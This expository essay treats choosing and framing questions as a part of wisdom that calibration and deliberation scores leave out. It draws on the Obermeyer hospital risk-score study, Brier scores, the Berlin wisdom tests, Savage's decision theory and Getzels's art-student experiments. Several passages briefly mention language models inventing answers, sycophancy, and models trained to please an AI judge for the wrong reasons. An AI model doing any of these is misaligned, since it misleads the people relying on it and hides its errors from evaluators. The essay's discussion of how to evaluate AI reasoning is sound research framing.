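# Choosing the right question as a part of wisdom, and whether AI can learn it

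## What it means to choose and frame a question

Problem formulation means deciding which question to take up, how to state it, and how to describe the situation it comes from, before trying to answer it. A person or a computer program can answer a badly formulated question well. Psychologists have studied problem formulation as part of creativity, and statisticians and data scientists have studied it as part of their own work. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have recently begun to test whether their systems can do it. A risk score that American hospitals used to allocate extra care is a well-documented example of poor problem formulation.

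### The hospital algorithm

Large US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, drawing on the scores, inputs and later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the program, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider it.

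The developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. They left race out of the inputs. As a forecast of cost, the score did well, and in particular it was well calibrated. Calibration is agreement between forecasts and what happens: a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. For a score that predicts money, the test compares averages, and Obermeyer and colleagues write the version for two groups as

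E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B].

White and Black patients with the same risk score should have the same average outcome. When the outcome was cost, the averages were nearly equal. At the median score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059.

The equation fails when the outcome is health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and white patients had 3.8. These counts miss undiagnosed illness, but laboratory results and vital signs, which depend less on diagnosis, also show that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia at a given score. The gap arises because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer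 and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of doctors and outright discrimination, but don't estimate how much each contributes. Whatever the reasons, the difference in spending meant that an accurate forecast of cost had to understate how sick Black patients were relative to white patients. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the enrollment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

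Human review did little to correct this. Doctors, who had access to patients' records, largely decided who joined, and 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black. Picking patients at random from each band of the score would have made that share 18.3%, and by the study's test, chance could easily explain the difference. Picking those with the worst predicted health from each band would have raised the share to 26.9%.

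Predicting cost was a reasonable choice. The program existed partly to save money, sick people cost more, and the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. To see the effect of this choice, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same data, changing only what each one predicted.

| What the algorithm learned to predict | Share of all costs in its top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
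|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predict reasonably well, even for outcomes they weren't built to predict, yet the Black share of the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers to try a new target that combined health with cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. By the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores under the original target. The new target cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

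### Picking a question, stating it, describing the situation

Several decisions lie behind that risk score, and it is easy to run them together.

One was the choice of question. The hospitals wanted to give places to the patients who would gain most from them. That is a question about cause and effect, and answering it requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the program, which is hard. The health systems instead asked an easier question, which patients would need the most care, and assumed that the neediest would gain the most. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) takes a starker example, about college admissions, from earlier writers. Some American universities use data to estimate how large a discount would sway each applicant. This can lead them to split a $20,000 scholarship for one needy student into four smaller ones for wealthier students,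 who pay the rest of their tuition and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. A university could have used the same records to ask how to assemble the most diverse class that reaches a given graduation rate, and the money would have gone to different students.

The next step is to state the question precisely. "Need" is not a column in an insurance database, so somebody chose a measurable substitute, next year's spending. Data scientists call the quantity they want to predict the target variable, and a measurable stand-in for it a proxy. In an example from Passi and Barocas, an employer who wants "good" salespeople may settle for predicted sales figures because sales are easier to monitor than a personable manner. The mismatch between the target and the proxy can also be much smaller. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes child-welfare offices that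 must decide which reports of possible neglect to follow up. Staff want to know how likely harm is if nobody follows up, but the records show what happened after earlier staff had made their decisions, and some children did well because they got help. In symbols, the office needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with characteristics X, but a model trained on the raw records estimates E[Y | X]. Such a model can predict the records accurately and still rate children whom help had protected as low-risk.

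Both the choice of a question and its wording depend on a frame, a description of the situation that determines what counts as relevant, which options exist and what a good outcome would be. The hospital's frame included a limited number of places, a ranking of patients by risk, and a claims history that stood for each patient's health. The options were to enroll a patient or not. Someone who began by describing a health system that gives some people less care than others for the same illness would have seen low spending by a very sick patient in the same data as a warning sign, and "who is going without care?" would have been an obvious question.

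In practice people do not take these steps in order. Passi and Barocas observed a corporate data science team for six months and found that its members negotiated the problem as they went, and that the available data shaped the question as much as the goal did. They use "problem formulation" mainly to mean turning a vague goal into something a model can predict, and Obermeyer and colleagues adopt that usage. The wider sense also includes choosing the question and framing it. Psychologists also distinguish problems given to the solver ready-made from problems the solver has to discover.

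### The qualities that researchers already measure

Studies of good judgment have mostly concerned themselves with other things. Calibration is one. A close relative is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability given for event i, oᵢ the outcome, and N the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. If she says 80% every day for ten days and it rains on eight of them, she averages 0.16. A colleague who says 100% before each of the eight wet days and 0% before the two dry ones scores a perfect 0. Both are calibrated, but their scores differ because the Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones.

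Intellectual humility is harder to quantify. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) defines it as the recognition that one's beliefs may be fallible and revisable, and cites evidence that people who have more of it judge and forecast more accurately. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because she recognizes that he knows more about a patient's history than she does.

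Good deliberation means looking for the facts and viewpoints that bear on a question, weighing them, and checking the conclusion before acting on it. Ron, a political consultant in the same article, plans for his candidate's victory, but he also imagines that the candidate has lost and works out what might have caused the loss.

### Wisdom as a set of strategies

Johnson and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists led by Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann of the University of Waterloo, start from the purpose of wisdom, which they say is to manage intractable problems, those that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimization. A problem can be intractable because the values at stake share no common scale, or because the outcome will change what the person wants. The possible outcomes may be impossible to list, let alone assign probabilities to. The process behind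 events may be shifting, or the case may be far outside anyone's experience. Sometimes a best answer exists, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computation. Besides Daphne and Ron, the article's one other example of wisdom is Willa, whose children are fighting about money. No formula trades a sum of money against a bond between siblings, and she draws on her own life to persuade them to compromise now for the sake of their relationship later.

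On this account, people approach such problems with strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies produce candidate solutions. Some are heuristics, rules of thumb like "prioritize family relationships" that use little information. Others are narratives, in which a person builds a causal story of the situation and uses it to predict what would happen next, as Ron does. Formal tools, such as the risk-scoring algorithms that Daphne might consult, are also object-level strategies. People have many of these strategies, and they conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" give opposite advice, though each is sound in some situations.

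Metacognitive strategies manage the object-level ones. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, and Johnson and colleagues give it three functions: getting the information a strategy needs, choosing between strategies that conflict, and checking whether the result is plausible. Willa, for example, would reconsider her usual advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. The skills involved are intellectual humility, deference to other people's expertise, considering the different ways a situation could unfold, seeking other perspectives, balancing conflicting interests, and "context adaptability", which means identifying what makes a situation like or unlike others. Daphne uses several of these in one consultation when she notices that she does not understand the symptoms, asks her colleague, considers whether his experience applies to this patient, and adopts his view.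 Johnson and colleagues think current AI is weakest in these skills. They point to language models that make up an answer when they should admit ignorance, and that misjudge the strength of their own evidence.

### Why split wisdom into traits

Breaking wisdom into named skills lets engineers work on it. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, Grossmann explains that wisdom has seemed "too philosophical, too human-centred to formalize for machines", and that a list of specific strategies turns it into a plan. Part of the benefit is in training, where developers usually reward a model for its outputs, which can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. If developers can name the strategy a situation calls for, they can reward the model only when both its strategy and its output are right, which is one of the methods Johnson and colleagues propose.

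Another reason is that nobody can tell whether one model is wiser than another without some kind of score. Tests of metacognition in AI have so far concentrated on whether a model's confidence is calibrated, because the methods are well developed and suit tasks with clear right answers. For the richer skills, Johnson and colleagues suggest giving models detailed social dilemmas and having human raters score the reasoning against criteria fixed in advance. Other models could do the scoring if their marks agree with the humans'. Early results suggest that this can work to some extent. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports a correlation of 0.595 between an AI judge's marks and human annotators' marks for the quality of reasoning on a set of difficult conceptual questions. It warns that the agreement might not last once developers train models against the judge.

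Other researchers are compiling lists of their own. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) evaluates AI agents' humility when pieces of knowledge conflict, separately from their accuracy. Forethought's *AI tools for collective epistemics* sketches "epistemic virtue evals", which would test models for bias, manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The questionnaire in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) scores models on practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance. Models averaged 90.4 out of 100 on practical wisdom, the highest of the five scores, which leaves little room to distinguish wiser models from less wise ones.

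There is also a safety argument for the list. *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’*, an essay written for a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, argues that wisdom is intuitive by nature, so people have to take it on faith. It recommends training AI to reason carefully, in steps a human can check, instead of trying to make it "wise". Someone who accepts that worry has a reason to prefer traits that outsiders can inspect over a general impression of wisdom.

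Any such list risks being mistaken for a full account when it covers only part of the subject. Thane Ruthenis's *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, a prize-winning entry in the same competition, defined wisdom as a set of higher-level rules of thumb for predicting the results of following one's ordinary ones. The philosopher David Manley, one of the judges, liked much of it but objected, in AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, that it identified one characteristic thing wise people do rather than wisdom itself.

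A more specific complaint of the same kind is that the lists leave out problem formulation. Critics argue that choosing and framing questions is a separate part of wisdom, and that a person or an AI could score well on calibration, humility and deliberation without being good at it. Of the skills that Johnson and colleagues name, context adaptability comes closest to covering it, but whether it does is part of the dispute.

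## The argument that scores for calibration and deliberation leave question choice out

Written out in steps, the complaint that lists of wise traits leave out problem formulation has four premises:

1. Evaluators compute every score for calibration or deliberation over questions or cases that somebody supplies.
2. Two people, or two AI systems, can score the same on supplied questions and still differ in which questions they would have raised.
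3. That difference affects how well they act.
4. Wisdom includes whatever makes someone act well in this way.

If all four are true, the scores miss part of wisdom. Calibration, humility and careful deliberation can still be parts of wisdom, and the argument does not establish how large the missing part is. The omission could also matter little in practice. If people who answer questions well nearly always raise good ones, a score for answering would be a fair guide to both skills.

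### Three forecasters

Suppose a small museum keeps its paintings in a basement near a river, and the director must decide before winter whether to move them upstairs. Her adviser Ines picks ten questions that bear on the decision, such as whether the river will pass the flood mark by January and whether the town will finish its new drain in time. She puts the chance of each at 80%, and eight of the ten happen. Tom gives 80% to ten predictions about football results and film awards, and eight of those come true. Both have a Brier score of 0.16, like the weather forecaster who said 80% every day.

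The formula uses only probabilities and outcomes, so the score doesn't depend on what the questions were about or whether anyone could use the answers. Tom's forecasts are as accurate as Ines's, but only Ines's help the director, who can plan around them.

A third forecaster, Vera, likes near-certainties. She makes a hundred predictions, for example that the town hall will still be standing next week, gives each a 99% chance, and is right 99 times. Her score is

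(99 × 0.01² + 1 × 0.99²) / 100 = 0.0099,

about a sixteenth of Ines's, and lower is better. The same thing happens at any level of confidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says p every time can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 50% and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1. So anyone who is free to pick the questions can improve the score by avoiding the doubtful ones, and decisions often depend on exactly those.

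Statisticians split the Brier score into three parts, and the split shows where Vera's advantage comes from:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures calibration error, and resolution measures how well a forecaster tells wet days from dry ones. Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the share of events that happened. Ines, Tom and Vera each gave the same probability every time, and that probability matched how often the events happened, so all three score zero on both reliability and resolution. The difference between 0.16 and 0.0099 comes entirely from the uncertainty term, which depends only on the questions.

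Forecasting tournaments can handle Vera's case by giving everyone the same questions, or by comparing each forecaster with someone who simply quotes the base rate. Vera does no better than that person. But neither method separates Ines from Tom, who could also tie on a shared list. An evaluator could list the questions the museum's decision depended on, score only those, and treat an unanswered question as a forecast of 50%. Tom would then score 0.25 against Ines's 0.16. This would separate them, but the evaluator has to know which questions mattered. A list made in advance omits any question its maker didn't think of, and a list made afterwards favors the risks that happened to come true.

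The example also requires a small correction to the first premise. Ines supplied her own questions, so "somebody" has to include the forecaster. The score still takes the set of questions as given, whoever drew it up.

### How psychologists test for wisdom

Psychologists' tests of wisdom use messier problems than flood forecasting and assess reasoning as well as results. In the best-known design, the Berlin wisdom paradigm, an interviewer hands participants a card describing a fictitious person's problem and asks them to think aloud about it. *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge* (Staudinger, Smith and Baltes, 1994) contains the cards. On one, Joyce, a 60-year-old widow who has just opened her own business, hears that her son is now alone with two small children. She is considering either giving up the business and living with him or helping to pay for child care. Participants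 are to say what Joyce should do and consider, and what additional information is needed.

Trained raters then mark the transcript from 1 to 7 on five criteria. Two are knowledge of facts about human life and knowledge of ways to handle its problems. The others are attention to the different contexts of a life and how they change with time, awareness that people's values differ, and the ability to recognize and manage uncertainty. Baltes and Staudinger (2000), in *Wisdom*, generally call an answer wise only if it scores high on all five, such as above 5. Few people manage this. Clinical psychologists, whose work consists largely of such problems, averaged 3.8.

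The scores are fairly stable, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.94 between tests a year apart, but a stable score can still leave something out. Before participants speak, the researchers have already decided that Joyce has a problem, that it is about work and family, and that there are two solutions to consider. They deliberately included the two options to give all participants equal leeway and encourage them to look at the problem from more than one side.

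Igor Grossmann's tests have a similar structure. *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, by Brienza, Kung and colleagues, describes how participants read about a conflict between people or groups and answer prompts such as "What do you think will happen next?" Coders then rate the answers for qualities such as humility, attention to other viewpoints and search for compromise. In a study of 4,463 people, the same researchers developed a questionnaire that comes closer to real life, the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. Respondents recall a recent conflict of their own, reconstruct where and how it happened, and rate 21 statements about what they did at the time, such as "Looked for different solutions as the situation evolved".

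Here the respondent supplies the case, but the researchers still specify its type. Their instructions ask for a single disagreement with a friend or workmate and rule out recurring problems. Someone who has had the same argument with a colleague every month for a year must pick one instance and report how wisely he handled it. Whether he ever asked why the argument keeps happening may reveal more about him, but none of the scale's seven themes covers that directly.

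*The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) confirms that performance tests of wisdom typically present people with difficult life problems. It also reports that different measures of wisdom tend to correlate at no more than 0.30, which suggests that each captures a different part of wisdom. This fits the argument but doesn't show that all the measures miss question choice. In the tests that Johnson and colleagues propose for AI, evaluators would likewise write the dilemmas and the models would respond to them.

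### Decision theory starts from a finished table

Formal decision theory is about what to do, so one might expect it to cover the choice of question. Its standard version comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), first published in 1954. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) lists the ingredients: a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts, and an agent's preferences among the acts. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. An agent whose preferences satisfy Savage's conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility,

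EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where P(s) is the probability of state s, and u(f(s)) is the value to the agent of what act f leads to in that state. The museum director's decision fits in a small table. It shows costs, so lower is better.

| | Basement floods (10%) | Basement stays dry (90%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the paintings upstairs | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Leave them in the basement | $50,000 | $0 | $5,000 |

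According to the table, the director should move the paintings. Then she realizes that the pipes above the upstairs gallery are old. "Basement stays dry" covers two different situations, one in which nothing goes wrong (80%) and one in which a pipe bursts upstairs (10%). If a burst pipe would do as much damage as a flood, moving the paintings has an expected cost of $3,000 + 0.1 × $50,000 = $8,000, while leaving them still costs $5,000. Leaving them is now the better choice. Her original probabilities and arithmetic were correct, but she had put two situations with different costs under one column heading.

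Savage knew of this limit. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside what he termed a small world, and complains that modern followers apply it everywhere. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains the term through two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large one you sometimes have to cross a bridge when you come to it. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer who designs a tin can, and can safely claim that no other design uses less tin, with one who designs an aircraft's flight controls for conditions so complex and uncertain that there may be no optimal design.

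The standard account of learning doesn't help the director think of the pipes. A person who learns by Bayes' rule shifts probability among the states already on her list and can't raise the probability of one that isn't on it. Philosophers and economists who study "awareness growth", the discovery of states, acts or consequences that a person had not considered, have proposed rules for what to do next. One proposal is to keep the old odds. The director would keep the odds of a flood at 1 to 9 and decide only how to divide the remaining 90% between burst pipes and an uneventful winter. Such a rule can help her adjust her beliefs sensibly only after she has thought of the pipes. *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory* (2016) takes another approach to large worlds and assigns a number to an event E, but somebody must first have named E.

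Decision theorists readily accept that someone has to formulate the problem before their theory applies. This supports the argument about wisdom, because it means a person can satisfy every rule of the theory and still be solving the wrong problem.

### Arlin's claim about wisdom

In a 1990 chapter, the psychologist Patricia Arlin made the further claim that the work done beforehand belongs to wisdom. The chapter describes wisdom as the art of problem finding, which means discovering or constructing a problem that nobody has yet posed. Arlin accepted that answers can be wise, but suggested that wisdom shows more in the questions people ask. The chapter draws on Max Wertheimer, who wrote in 1945 that the most important thing in a great discovery is often finding a certain question, and on Jean Piaget, who thought new problems were often more important than accepted solutions.

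Wertheimer and Piaget were writing about discovery and research, and Arlin extended the point to wisdom by a suggestive but fairly weak analogy, since a physicist can find a great question and still make a mess of her life. But the argument requires only that question choice be some part of wisdom, which is much less than Arlin claimed, and ordinary cases support it. For example, a father might spend months asking how to make his son do his homework when the boy has stopped sleeping. Even if the father is patient, listens to advice and admits that each of his methods might fail, few people would call his handling of the matter wise.

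Baltes and Staudinger, who designed the Berlin test, largely agree. They mention Arlin's work on mature thinkers' ability to identify problems, and describe that ability as one important facet of the expertise they study. They also say that no single method can capture everything wisdom means. The remaining dispute is whether the existing scores already measure that ability.

### Does good deliberation already include reframing?

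A defender of the existing scores can say that they cover question choice, because deliberating well includes asking whether one has the right question. Textbook accounts of problem solving begin with recognizing and defining the problem. Glück and Weststrate, drawing on studies of what people regard as wise behavior, put gaining an unbiased understanding of the problem before thinking about solutions.

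This is a reasonable view of what "deliberation" means, but a broader definition doesn't change anyone's marks, so Ines and Tom still tie. The objection removes the gap only if people who reframe well get better marks than people who don't, and that depends on the details of each test.

Participants in the Berlin test do choose questions to some extent. Interviewers tell them to ask for any further information they need, explaining that they can't supply the answers but want to know what people would ask. Afterwards, they ask which piece of information was most important and why. Someone holding Joyce's card could ask whether her son wants his mother to move in, which the card doesn't mention. Staudinger and colleagues also tell raters to look for people who decide on the most important goals before choosing the means. Some of the problems are very open. One card says only that people sometimes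 realize they have not achieved what they once planned to, and asks what they should do and consider. According to *Thin-Slice Measurement of Wisdom*, the original problems were vague to bring out this more general thinking rather than concrete advice.

A study reported by Baltes and Staudinger also offers some indirect evidence. It tried to predict people's wisdom scores from 33 other measures. Measures of creativity and thinking style explained 15% of the variation in scores beyond what the other measures explained, compared with 2% each for intelligence and personality. One of the thinking styles that predicted higher scores was a liking for moving beyond existing rules. People like that may also be readier to question a problem as stated, but the study didn't test this.

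So the objection closes part of the gap for reframing a problem that someone else has presented, but none of it for noticing a problem that isn't on a card. The manual credits people for judging which sources of information are relevant "for a given problem", and the cards always supply the problem. A wise friend of Joyce's might have noticed a year earlier that her son's household was in trouble, but participants can't gain or lose marks for noticing that. More cards wouldn't help, because anyone handed a card already knows that there is a problem and roughly where it lies. To test whether people notice problems, researchers would have to describe a situation without announcing that it contains one, and see what people raise.

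Despite the objection, the Brier score leaves question choice out. It gives no credit to a forecaster who realizes halfway through that she has been answering the wrong question and says so.

### Do goals settle which questions to ask?

Another objection is that once an agent has a goal, it has little choice left about which questions to ask. The questions worth asking are those whose answers would change what the agent does, and the goal determines which those are. Ines wanted to help the museum and Tom wanted to talk about football. On this view, their questions differed because their aims did, and nobody should expect a score for skill to measure that difference.

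This is right in a small world, and it removes the gap there. If the director's table has the correct columns, she can calculate which uncertainty to resolve first, and so can a computer. Two agents with the same table, the same goal and enough time to compute would choose the same question, or equally good ones. Choosing questions would take no talent beyond the ability to do the calculation.

Outside small worlds, people have to build the table, and a goal doesn't tell them how. The director already wanted undamaged paintings before she thought of the pipes. The hospitals that ranked patients by predicted cost also had a clear aim, but still asked the wrong question. Goals can also be in doubt. Johnson and colleagues describe specifying a goal as a prototypical example of the intractable problems for which people need wisdom. Their immediate concern is AI, whose goals they think are likely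 to be wrongly specified or become obsolete if set in advance. An agent that treats its goal as settled will not ask whether it is still the right one. But no one can pursue such doubts indefinitely, because each choice of question seems to raise another about how to choose.

Question choice also makes little difference to how well some people act, because someone else chooses their questions. A meteorologist whose employer wants tomorrow's chance of rain loses little by never wondering what else she might forecast. The argument's third premise holds for people who have some say in the question, such as the director, who decides what to ask her advisers, and any adviser she expects to bring up things she hasn't asked about.

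### Wisdom or cleverness?

The claim that question choice belongs to wisdom faces a moral objection. A swindler who asks which pensioners live alone and were recently widowed has chosen a question that suits his purpose well. Aristotle distinguished cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever aim one has, from practical wisdom, which requires a good aim. If choosing questions well helps the swindler as much as it helps an honest person, perhaps it is only cleverness.

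But the swindler also benefits from calibrated estimates of who will pay, from checking his plan for weaknesses, and from understanding how his victims see the situation. Anyone who excludes question choice from wisdom because bad people can use it has to exclude calibration and much of deliberation for the same reason. So the objection can't justify scoring calibration and deliberation while leaving question choice out.

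Many wisdom researchers avoid the difficulty by treating such skills as ingredients that amount to wisdom only when combined with good aims. Baltes and Staudinger describe wisdom as a coordination of mind and virtue, and were considering whether to make concern for one's own and other people's well-being an explicit sixth feature of their model. Glück and Weststrate argue that knowledge and self-reflection lead to wise behavior in difficult situations only if a person is also open, concerned for others and able to regulate emotions. Johnson and colleagues cite evidence that people with wise metacognition are more oriented toward the common good, but they leave open whether someone could turn a wise AI to malicious ends. On all these accounts, question choice can be an ingredient of wisdom in the same way as the skills researchers already measure. Calling it cleverness instead narrows the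 definition of wisdom, and the Brier score and the Berlin marks still don't measure it.

The objection does expose an ambiguity in the argument, because acting "well" can mean acting effectively or acting rightly. If it means effectively, the museum example shows that question choice matters. But the swindler also acts well in that sense, and wisdom probably doesn't include everything that makes people effective. If it means rightly, wisdom surely includes whatever makes people act that way. But someone would then have to show that people who choose better questions act more rightly, and neither the forecasters nor Savage's theory gives any reason to think they do.

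The argument needs only the weaker claim that, among people with decent aims, those who see which question matters will usually do more good than those who don't. A wise person therefore needs this skill, though having it doesn't make someone wise. The museum director could then use a test of question choice to learn something about her advisers that she couldn't learn from their Brier scores, but she would still have to find out separately whether they wanted to protect the paintings or steal them.

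## How finding a problem differs from solving one

In the 1960s, Jacob Getzels, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, studied anecdotes about creative scientists and concluded that they stood out less for solving problems than for seeing new ones. He called a problem that is already stated for the solver a presented problem, and one that the solver has to formulate a discovered problem. "What is the area of a field 40 meters long and 20 wide?" is a presented problem, and so is the problem that the interviewer gives each participant in the Berlin wisdom test. A farmer who has 120 meters of fence and starts to wonder which shape of field would give her sheep the most grass has discovered a problem, even though mathematicians solved it long ago.

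The difference between finding a problem and solving one is a matter of degree. A 1971 paper by Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels, reprinted in *The Systems Model of Creativity* (Csikszentmihalyi, 2014), places problems on a continuum according to how much of the problem is clear at the start, how much of the method is at hand, and how far people agree on what a good solution would be. Getzels later expanded this into ten types, which Abdulla (2016) lists in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding*. In three types, somebody gives the solver the problem. In five, the problem exists but the solver has yet to identify it, like a leak behind a wall. In the last two, the problem doesn't exist until somebody invents it. Within each group, the types differ in whether the solver, or anyone else, knows a method.

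In this scheme, a presented problem can be extremely hard. A mathematician working on a famous conjecture may need twenty years and an entirely new method, but she did not have to find the question. Conversely, a discovered problem can be trivial to solve once someone has stated it.

### Five kinds of problem finding

A problem is ill-defined when the goal, the route to it or the obstacles are unclear. *The Creative Problem Finding Hierarchy* (Abdulla and Cramond, 2019) divides problem finding into five processes and orders them by how ill-defined the problem is. It also proposes that the work shifts from mostly producing ideas to mostly judging them as problems become better defined. The table applies the five processes to Ruth, who cooks for a family of four.

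| Process | State of the problem | Producing and judging ideas | In Ruth's kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Does not exist yet, and she has no information about it | Mostly producing | While peeling potatoes, Ruth wonders whether her children could learn her grandmother's dishes, which nobody ever wrote down. |
| Formulation | Does not exist yet, but she has some information to build on | More producing than judging | Looking at the family calendar, she feels that something is missing. She ends up asking how all four could eat together once a week. |
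| Construction | Known, but needs a new form | Both equally | The family throws away too much food. Ruth turns "How do we buy less?" into "Why do we cook for four when two are home?" |
| Identification | Exists, but she has not recognized it | More judging than producing | The milk keeps going sour early. Ruth compares several explanations and concludes that the refrigerator is too warm. |
| Definition | Known, but needs an exact statement | Mostly judging | Ruth considers several ways to state the waste problem, and settles on getting bread and salad eaten within three days. |

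Abdulla thinks people move back and forth between finding and solving, and may need any of the five late in the work. The five are not steps taken in order. "Formulation" here has a narrower meaning than "problem formulation" in the wide sense.

The borders between the processes are not sharp. Ruth's family had been eating separately for months before she looked at the calendar, so someone could say that she identified an existing problem rather than formulated a new one. Abdulla admits that these processes are hard to observe and that researchers have to infer how much producing and judging went on. The order is a proposal to be tested and so far rests mainly on earlier theories.

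Most researchers do not draw such distinctions. In 199 works from 1960 to 2015, Abdulla found 13 terms, including problem discovery, construction, identification and framing. About half the works used "problem finding", and people who study mathematics teaching nearly always wrote "problem posing". Only a few authors explained how any of the terms differed, and several switched between them within one work. Abdulla and Cramond recommend that researchers use "problem finding", or at least define any other term they use. Without such definitions, a study of "problem construction" and a study of "problem identification" may well measure the same thing.

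### The art students and the 27 objects

The best-known evidence that problem finding matters comes from Csikszentmihalyi's doctoral research with Getzels at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. He chose art partly because an observer can watch a whole drawing being made, including the false starts, instead of relying on the artist's memory.

The 1971 paper covers 31 male students in their third and fourth years. Each came alone to a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, including a bunch of grapes, an antique book, a gearshift and a prism. He moved the ones he liked to a second table, arranged them, and drew until he thought the drawing was finished. According to the paper, there was no time limit, but Sawyer, in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, gives a limit of one hour and describes students who experimented for as long as 50 minutes and then had to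 rush. Of the 31 students, 23 said that working in this setting differed little from how they usually worked.

An observer took notes and photographs, from which the researchers scored each student on six measures. Three covered the time before he began to draw:

- how many objects he touched;
- how unusual his chosen objects were, compared with what the other students picked (the book was the most popular and the lens the least);
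- how closely he explored them, from simply carrying them across to looking through the prism or folding the hat into new shapes.

The other three measures covered the drawing itself. The researchers worked out what share of the total time had passed before a photograph showed the final structure. They noted whether the student changed paper, switched materials or rearranged the objects. They also scored how far the drawing departed from the arrangement on the table, giving high marks for moving things around on the page or adding things that were not there. For each stage, a student received one point, plus another for every measure on which he was above the group's median, so the totals ran from 1 to 4.

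Five well-known artists and critics then rated the drawings from 1 to 9 for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had made them. The table gives the correlations between the students' behavior and the combined ratings. A correlation of 1 means the two rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| What the researchers scored | Originality | Overall value | Craftsmanship |
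|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects touched | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Unusualness of objects chosen | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Exploration before drawing | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| **Total before drawing** | **0.54** | **0.40** | **0.28** |
| Time until the final structure appeared | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Exploration while drawing | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Departures from the arrangement | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
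| **Total while drawing** | **0.38** | **0.27** | **0.12** |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Calculated this way, behavior before drawing accounts for about 29% of the differences in originality and 8% of the differences in craftsmanship. Getzels's theory predicts this pattern, since technical skill is part of solving a problem.

The row for the time until a drawing's final structure appeared does not fit the usual account, because that time had almost no relation to either originality or overall value. In his introduction to the 2014 volume, Csikszentmihalyi contrasts drawings that an observer could recognize from the first charcoal strokes with drawings that changed completely along the way, and reports that experts preferred the second kind. The time until the final structure appeared is the measure closest to this contrast. The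 students with original drawings had explored the objects and altered what they saw, but they had not necessarily put off committing to a composition.

### What else could explain the result

The study had only 31 students, so its correlation of 0.54 is imprecise. Abdulla calculates a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.75, which means the true relation could be fairly weak or very strong. The critics also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.31 for originality and 0.22 for craftsmanship, partly because one of them equated originality with honesty and naivety. Adding up five ratings evens out some of this disagreement and raises the reliability for originality to 0.69. Disagreement of this kind usually makes a correlation look smaller than it is, so it doesn't account for the result.

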